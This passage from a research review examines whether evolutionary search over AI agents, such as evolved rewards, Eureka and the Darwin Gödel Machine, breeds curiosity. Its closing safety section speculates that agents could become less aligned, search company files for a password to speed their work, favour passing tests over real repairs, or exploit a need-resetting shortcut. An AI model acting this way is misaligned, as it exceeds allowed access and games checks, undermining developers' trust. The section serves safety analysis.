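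The notes *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms (2026)* give some figures from the published article. Disco57 scored 13.86 on Atari, higher than earlier hand-designed rules. Disco103 did about as well on Atari and better on every other benchmark in the main comparison. Some of that improvement isn't evidence of transfer, because Disco103 trained on ProcGen and DMLab-30. But it also did better than Disco57 on environments that neither search had used, and reached human level on one of them, the survival game Crafter.

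The broader search also used more computation. According to the same notes, Disco57 took 64 hours on 1,024 processor cores with 128 agents, and Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 cores with 206 agents, which is nearly 1.9 times as many core-hours. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of more varied environments from that of a bigger search.

*GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) applied the same discovery method to 16 tasks generated by random neural networks. Agents learned better with the resulting rule than with its untrained version in all 26 games tested, but the rule did worse than Disco103 in five of the six games that people had designed. A lack of variety in the tasks could be the cause, but the search was also far smaller, with about 225 million agent steps compared with roughly 34 billion for Disco57. To test breadth more fairly, Gaspard proposes comparing a search that reuses a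 fixed set of games with one that keeps receiving new games, using the same number of steps for both.

#### Whether broader searches produced better exploration

A rule that works in more environments doesn't necessarily explore more. In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, Luo (2026) tested Disco103 on DeepSea, a task in which one sequence of moves leads to the main reward. The longer the sequence, the harder the reward is to find. With 12 moves, agents solved the task in 12 of 15 runs using Disco103, 11 using A2C and 11 using DQN, a standard algorithm. With longer sequences, none of the three solved it in more than half of the runs.

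A separate test on DeepSea measured how often agents found the reward. With 12 moves per attempt and 12,000 attempts per run, Disco103 found it in 11 of 15 runs, while A2C found it in all 15. Each move has two choices, so an agent acting at random has a 1 in 4,096 chance of finding the reward on each attempt, and about a 95% chance of finding it at least once in 12,000 attempts. The search over 103 environments therefore did not produce a rule that explored unusually well on this task. This is only weak evidence against the assumption that searching over a broad set of environments produces curiosity, because DeepSea is one artificial task and Disco103 is not a reward for exploring.

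### From learning rules to rewards

Searching over a wider range of environments may help rewards as it helps learning rules, because an outer loop selects both by how well new agents learn, and both stay fixed across lifetimes. Candidate rewards or learning rules that perform equally well during the search can perform differently in other environments, as Metoyer's two rewards did on KeyCorridor. Adding environments to the search can reveal such differences in time to affect which candidates are selected. More tasks also helped in *DiscoGen (2026)*, where the search improves AI systems that design algorithms.

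But a learning rule usually can't store the facts that make a reward specific. The rule in the experiments of Jackson and colleagues receives rewards, end-of-episode signals, and the agent's action probabilities and predictions. It doesn't receive the position of a wall or the identity of an object, so it can't contain a preference for keys. More environments can make such a rule more widely useful, but the rule has no specific drives for generic ones to replace. These experiments therefore don't test the claim that variety selects for curiosity, which is about that replacement.

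Some searches over rewards have the same restriction. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning (2025)* evolves a reward for agents that learn to imitate an expert, using a single simplified version of Space Invaders. The best reward was:

r(x) = 0.5 × sigmoid(x) × [tanh(x) + 1]

The input x comes from a second neural network that classifies behaviour by whether it looks like the expert's. Sigmoid and tanh are standard S-shaped functions, so the reward rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as x increases. The search used only one game, but the formula has no term for spaceships or aliens, so the reward is generic, as with the curiosity programs of Alet and colleagues.

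A bad reward can also do more harm than a bad learning rule. An agent with an inefficient rule still learns from the new task's own reward, so it may succeed slowly, but an evolved reward changes what the agent tries to achieve. In the example with five kinds of object, if a curious agent has a poor learning rule and must try each inedible kind twice before giving up on it, it gets 16 meals on average over 20 days instead of 18. An agent whose reward makes it eat only berries gets no meals if the berries are inedible, however efficiently it learns.

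## What follows for evolutionary search over AI agents

Developers now use evolutionary search to improve AI agents, so the debate about curiosity has practical consequences. One might reason that agents will acquire generic drives such as curiosity if they evolve on a broad set of tasks, but not if they evolve on a narrow one. If so, a developer who worries about agents exploring systems unrelated to their work could keep the tasks narrow.

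This inference applies only to agents that resemble the ones in the experiments. It requires that:

- agents inherit an internal reward that the search can change, and the reward space includes some way to reward novelty;
- each agent learns from that reward during its lifetime, starting without the behaviour its ancestors learned;
- the agent has limits, such as poor memory or shallow planning, since an exploration bonus does nothing for a perfect planner;
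- the tasks differ in ways that matter to a new agent, which can't know the relevant facts at the start but can discover them in time to use them.

Three kinds of evolved AI agent come close to this description, but none of them meets all four conditions.

### Evolved rewards in a population of game players

In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained 30 agents to play Capture the Flag in a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams try to carry each other's flag back to their own base, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. Each agent's internal reward was a table of 13 numbers, one for each kind of game event, such as picking up a flag. The agents learned from these rewards, while the outer loop compared them by their estimated chance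 of winning. An agent that lost this comparison copied the better agent's rewards, learning settings and neural network. Each copied reward then had a 5% chance of changing by 20%.

The agents needed an internal reward because they heavily discounted future rewards. They acted 15 times a second and discounted reward by 1% per step, so a reward one minute away counted for about 0.01% as much as an immediate one. Agents rewarded only for the result of the match learned nothing.

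The positions of walls, bases and flags changed from game to game, so the agents had plenty to discover. But the search couldn't have evolved a reward for curiosity, because none of the 13 events involves novelty. A change of 20% also can't turn a penalty into a reward, so every event kept the sign that Jaderberg and colleagues gave it. The search could only adjust the size of each reward or penalty, such as the reward for capturing a flag or the penalty for being tagged by an opponent.

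The agents still found their way around unfamiliar maps. Once they had discovered the entrances to the two bases, they mostly recalled memories formed at those entrances. Their learning rule encouraged some randomness in their actions, and they inherited both the strength of that encouragement and a network that already contained the habits of earlier winners. Either the randomness or the inherited habits could have led them to explore without a reward for novelty.

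### Reward code written by language models

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) applies Singh and colleagues' problem definition to simulated robots. The language model GPT-4 reads an environment's code and a description of the task, then writes 16 reward functions. A standard learning algorithm trains a robot with each one. GPT-4 then receives the best function, with a summary of how its terms changed during training, and writes 16 more. Ma and colleagues did five runs of five rounds each, for a total of 400 candidates per task. The resulting rewards beat those written by human experts on 83% of 29 tasks.

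This is the closest of the three kinds of system to the optimal reward problem, since only the reward passes from one round to the next and each robot learns from scratch. But Ma and colleagues score each robot's final behaviour, not its whole lifetime, so the time it spends exploring doesn't count against it. This should make an exploration bonus easier to evolve than in the experiments of Singh and colleagues.

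Other features of the set-up make it harder. Ma and colleagues ran a separate search for each task, so no reward had to work on more than one. Their rewards are also functions of the environment's current state and the robot's action. In an example for a robot hand turning an object, one term rewards an orientation close to the goal, another rewards fingertips close to the object, and the last penalizes spinning too fast. Like Niekum's reward programs, such a function can't detect novelty unless the environment keeps a record of the past.

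Ma and colleagues do describe some of their rewards as novel, but they mean that the rewards correlate weakly with those written by people.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reviews several later systems that pass on more than the reward. R\* makes a quarter of each batch by inserting a term from one archived reward into another, without calling the language model. ROSKA starts each new robot from a blend of the previous best network and a random one, so some behaviour is inherited too. A 2026 system searches for the agent's observations and its reward together. If those observations can include a record of the past, the reward could use it to detect novelty, which would remove one obstacle to evolving curiosity. *RF-Agent* (2026) searches a branching tree of reward functions, but it uses the same two collections of robot tasks as Ma and colleagues.

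### Agents that rewrite their own code

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the evolution of agents that write software. Each agent consists of a language model and the code around it, which contains the agent's instructions, tools and working procedure. An agent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes an improvement and edits its code to create a child. The child attempts a set of programming tasks and, if it can still edit code, joins an archive of possible parents. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks it attempted from SWE-bench, a collection of problems from real Python projects, compared with 20% for the original agent.

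The child agents inherit code but no internal reward. The language model's weights never change, and the agents don't learn from rewards while they work. The experiment therefore can't show whether drives evolve, however varied its tasks are.

Some of the changes in evolved agents look exploratory. The agents made several attempts at a task, considered earlier attempts before making new ones, and used another model to choose the best solution. An agent can follow these working methods without having any preference for novelty.

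Zhang and colleagues instead built a preference for less-explored agents into the outer loop. An agent's chance of becoming a parent rises with its score and falls with the number of working children it already has. This resembles a visit-count bonus applied to families of agents. It probably helped, because a version that always modified the latest agent did worse, and two of the best agent's ancestors scored below their own parents. But the agents couldn't edit this rule, so it didn't evolve.

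Newer systems relax some of these restrictions. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how promising a clade (an agent and its descendants) is, and Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while it works. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can also edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. If that procedure included the choice of parents, a preference for neglected families could evolve. That preference would still concern which code to modify and would not reward an agent for exploring during a task.

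| Condition | Game players (Jaderberg and colleagues) | Robots (Ma and colleagues) | Software agents (Zhang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited reward | Yes, as 13 numbers | Yes, as code | No |
| Reward can depend on novelty | No | Only if the environment records the past | No reward |
| New agents learn from the reward from scratch | No, they copy a trained network | Yes | No |
| Limited agents | Yes | Yes | Yes |
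| Variation that matters | Yes, in the maps | Little within one search | Yes, in the code to repair |

### Exploring without a reward for it

Even a search that met every condition might not produce curiosity, because agents can learn to explore solely to do better at the task. Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, proposed that an agent rewarded only for the task will explore if the task repeats, so that what the agent learns stays useful, if the agent remembers earlier attempts, and if its training gives an action credit for rewards that arrive in later attempts.

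They tested this by training Llama 3.2 3B, a small pretrained language model, to estimate the value of each possible action from a record of recent actions, observations and rewards. In one task, the agent chose among three arms of a gambling machine, each with its own fixed chance of paying out. In the other, Frozen Lake, it had to cross a grid to a goal without falling into holes, and earned more the sooner it arrived. After each attempt, a new machine or grid replaced the old one with probability 1/n, so each lasted n attempts on average.

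In the table below, a score of 0 is the average for random actions and 1 is the performance of an agent that already knows the best choice. The table also includes Thompson sampling, a standard method that explores by design. It keeps a range of plausible values for each arm, draws one value at random from each range and picks the arm with the highest draw.

| Average attempts before the task changes (n) | Gambling machine, trained agent | Gambling machine, Thompson sampling | Frozen Lake, trained agent |
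|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.704 | 0.614 | 0.670 |
| 10 | 0.509 | 0.339 | 0.441 |
| 3 | 0.325 | 0.092 | 0.254 |
| 1 | 0.043 | −0.066 | −0.050 |

The agent's score also depended on the size of its memory. With n at 30, cutting the memory from 1,024 tokens (units of the agent's record) to 64 lowered the score on the gambling machine to 0.547, and cutting it to 32 left the agent no better than chance. In Frozen Lake, where each attempt takes up more of the record, a smaller cut, to 256 tokens, lowered the score from 0.670 to 0.120.

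The third condition mattered less. Rentschler and Roberts trained some agents to value only the reward from the current attempt, which removes any incentive to gather information for later. On the gambling machine, these agents explored anyway and did about as well as before. In Frozen Lake, the score fell to 0.408, but that was still well above chance. They suggest that the network's estimates vary with the details of its record almost as if it were drawing values at random, which would make its choices resemble Thompson sampling. They don't claim to have established this mechanism.

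A low score when n is 1 shows that exploring had no benefit, but it doesn't show that the agent stopped exploring. Every attempt takes place on a new machine, so nothing the agent learns can help it later. Thompson sampling also scored about zero there, although it never stopped exploring.

Rentschler and Roberts also recorded what the agents did. On the gambling machine, the agents' choices varied at first and became more predictable with experience, as one would expect from exploration. The pattern in Frozen Lake is less clear. Rentschler and Roberts describe wide exploration in early attempts that later narrows to good paths, but over the first three attempts on one grid the agents spent 85% of their time on two squares. From the eighth attempt on, that share was 73%. The agents did learn to avoid the holes, where their share of time fell from about 9% to almost none. Rentschler and Roberts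 report that some agents wasted time walking into walls, which may explain the early 85%.

The training data already contained exploration because it came from agents that acted at random. The trained agents had no bonus for exploring, but they also didn't have to discover anything to get data to learn from. An animal or a robot that gathers its own experience doesn't have this advantage.

Other work still gives the general claim good support. A perfect planner explores without an exploration bonus, and the networks of Lange and Sprekeler learned to explore when it was worthwhile. A search over learning rules, such as the one language models carry out in *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026), could also make agents explore more without changing their reward.

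This is a problem for the inference about broad tasks, but not for the idea that curiosity makes up for an agent's limits. The agents in Frozen Lake explored usefully only when they had enough memory. Rentschler and Roberts did not try a recency bonus, which might have helped agents with less memory, as it helped the foraging agents that couldn't remember which corridors they had checked.

Their experiment also doesn't test the effect of how widely the environments vary. Changing n alters how long a fact stays true, but not how much the machines and grids differ from one another. If the grid had been the same every time, training could have stored the route to the goal in the network, and the agent would have had no reason to explore.

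For a developer, the risk of an exploration bonus is that it keeps rewarding exploration after there is nothing useful left to find, unless the search has also evolved a way to switch it off. An agent that explores only for the task should stop once it knows enough, but in an unfamiliar setting it may misjudge when that is and explore too much even without a bonus.

### When a language model supplies the idea

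If a search over agents' code produced something like curiosity, such as an instruction to prefer untried approaches, the idea may have come from the language model's training text and not from selection. The same applies to rewards written by language models. Ma and colleagues note that their robot benchmarks came out around or after September 2021, when GPT-4's training data ends, so GPT-4 is unlikely to have learned much about those tasks. This makes it less likely that GPT-4 copied the experts' rewards, but it could still have known about exploration bonuses in general, which are decades older.

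The smaller the search, the more its result depends on what the language model proposes. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) used a version of Ma and colleagues' method as a baseline, with a much newer model, GPT-6 Astra. The search ran for only two rounds of two candidates each. A novelty term in the winning candidate from such a search would reflect Astra's habits more than selection.

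Comparing proposed code with surviving code works only if the language model can't see earlier results, but agents that rewrite themselves rely on their test logs. A better control would be a second search with scores and logs shuffled among the candidates. If a preference for novelty became more common in the real search than in the shuffled one, selection would be the likely reason. Zhang and colleagues' archive records every agent's ancestry, which would make this easier to count.

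Designers also add curiosity to language models directly. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), current methods adapt older rewards for novelty, but a model can earn some of these rewards by producing incoherent text. *CDE* (2025) describes a bonus for responses to which the model assigns low probability. The bonus is capped at a fixed fraction of the task reward, so a response that earns no task reward gets no bonus. People chose the bonus and the cap, so models trained this way are not evidence that selection favours curiosity.

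### What broad training improves

Training on varied tasks can help language-model agents with new ones, which might seem to support the inference. In *Gym-V*, Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) built 179 visual environments in ten categories, including puzzles, games and navigation. They found that training on categories that call for diverse skills also helped agents in other categories, while narrow training could make them worse at tasks outside it.

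Training on more environments doesn't always improve agents. In *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained agents on increasing numbers of environments, up to 200, with the same total computation. Performance went up and down instead of rising steadily. They also compared agents trained on one environment each with a single agent trained on a mixture. With images, the specialists averaged 48.4 and the mixed agent 43.2, a relative drop of 10.7%. When text replaced the images, the drop was only 1.3%, although the tasks followed the same logic. Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to training updates that conflict more when the agent has to work from images.

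They then selected 30 environments that together required all 72 core abilities they had identified, avoiding environments that were redundant or conflicted with others. Training on these 30 could beat training on all 200. Jackson and colleagues likewise found with grid levels that the choice of environments can matter more than their number.

In both projects, people wrote the rewards, and training changed only the agents' behaviour. The agents became better or worse at certain tasks, but the results don't show whether broad tasks produce curiosity. Oh and colleagues' search over 103 environments has the same limitation, because it produced a learning rule rather than a reward function. These results are more useful for estimating what a developer would lose by narrowing the tasks.

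### Predictions for safety

Zhang and colleagues warn that if benchmarks leave out properties such as safety, self-improvement could make agents less aligned with human intentions over successive generations. They found no harmful behaviour in their own agents, which ran in isolated environments with strict time limits. If agents did inherit a reward, the drives a developer should expect would depend on why rewards for exploring evolve. The predictions below are inferences from the three explanations, and no experiment described so far tests them on AI agents like these.

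| Explanation | Drives to expect | Effect of narrowing the tasks | Main cost of narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied environments select for curiosity | Generic drives in broad searches, specific ones in narrow searches | Prevents curiosity, but perhaps only if the tasks are nearly identical | Agents don't investigate when something changes |
| Curiosity makes up for the agent's limits | Whatever offsets the agent's weaknesses | Small, as long as the limits remain | Poorer performance on other tasks, for little gain in safety |
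| The search encodes whatever the environments share | A mixture, including drives tied to how developers test agents | Replaces some generic drives with specific ones | Drives that fail or do harm elsewhere |

If varied environments select for curiosity, using moderately specialized tasks in the search probably wouldn't prevent it. In the four-corner example, a novelty bonus was a net benefit until the food was in the same corner in 95% of environments. When tasks are that similar, agents may also have stopped learning, like the networks of Lange and Sprekeler that chose the safe arm even when the other was better. Such an agent wouldn't leave its task to explore, but it might continue a fixed routine after the routine became harmful.

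If curiosity makes up for an agent's limited memory or planning, a developer could reduce it more effectively by improving those abilities. The agent would still explore whenever this helped with its task, and that may be the behaviour the developer was worried about. For example, an agent with no curiosity might still search a company's files for a password because it would speed up its work.

If the search encodes whatever the tasks share, it may also encode how developers score them. SWE-bench counts a problem as solved when the repaired program passes certain tests, so an evolved reward could favour passing tests over repairing programs. Adding more tasks of the same kind would strengthen this preference, because they are also scored by tests. Varying the scoring method should weaken it. The agents could still exploit anything the search had left out, as Metoyer's did in *Found by Search,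 Broken by a Shortcut* when they gained an action that reset their needs.

Zhang and colleagues provide a rough estimate of how much breadth of skill agents lose when the search uses a narrower set of tasks. They ran one search using only Python tasks from Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages. The resulting agent was slightly better at Python than an agent from a search on all the languages. It was worse at the other languages, though still well ahead of the original agent. Agents from a search on one benchmark also improved on the other. The agent evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot tasks, up from 14.2%, and the agent evolved on Polyglot solved 24.5% of SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0%. These agents therefore lost some breadth by specializing, but far from all of it. Specializing even improved performance on the training task for Zhu and colleagues' agents that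 worked from images.

A developer can also limit drives more directly by controlling what agents inherit. If people write the reward and the search can't change it, no new reward can evolve. If the search writes rewards as code, as in the work of Ma and colleagues, people can read the code and check it for novelty terms. Neither measure rules out exploration. In the Boxes experiment, a penalty for every hungry step made agents explore although no reward had a novelty term, and the agents of Rentschler and Roberts explored with no reward beyond the task itself.
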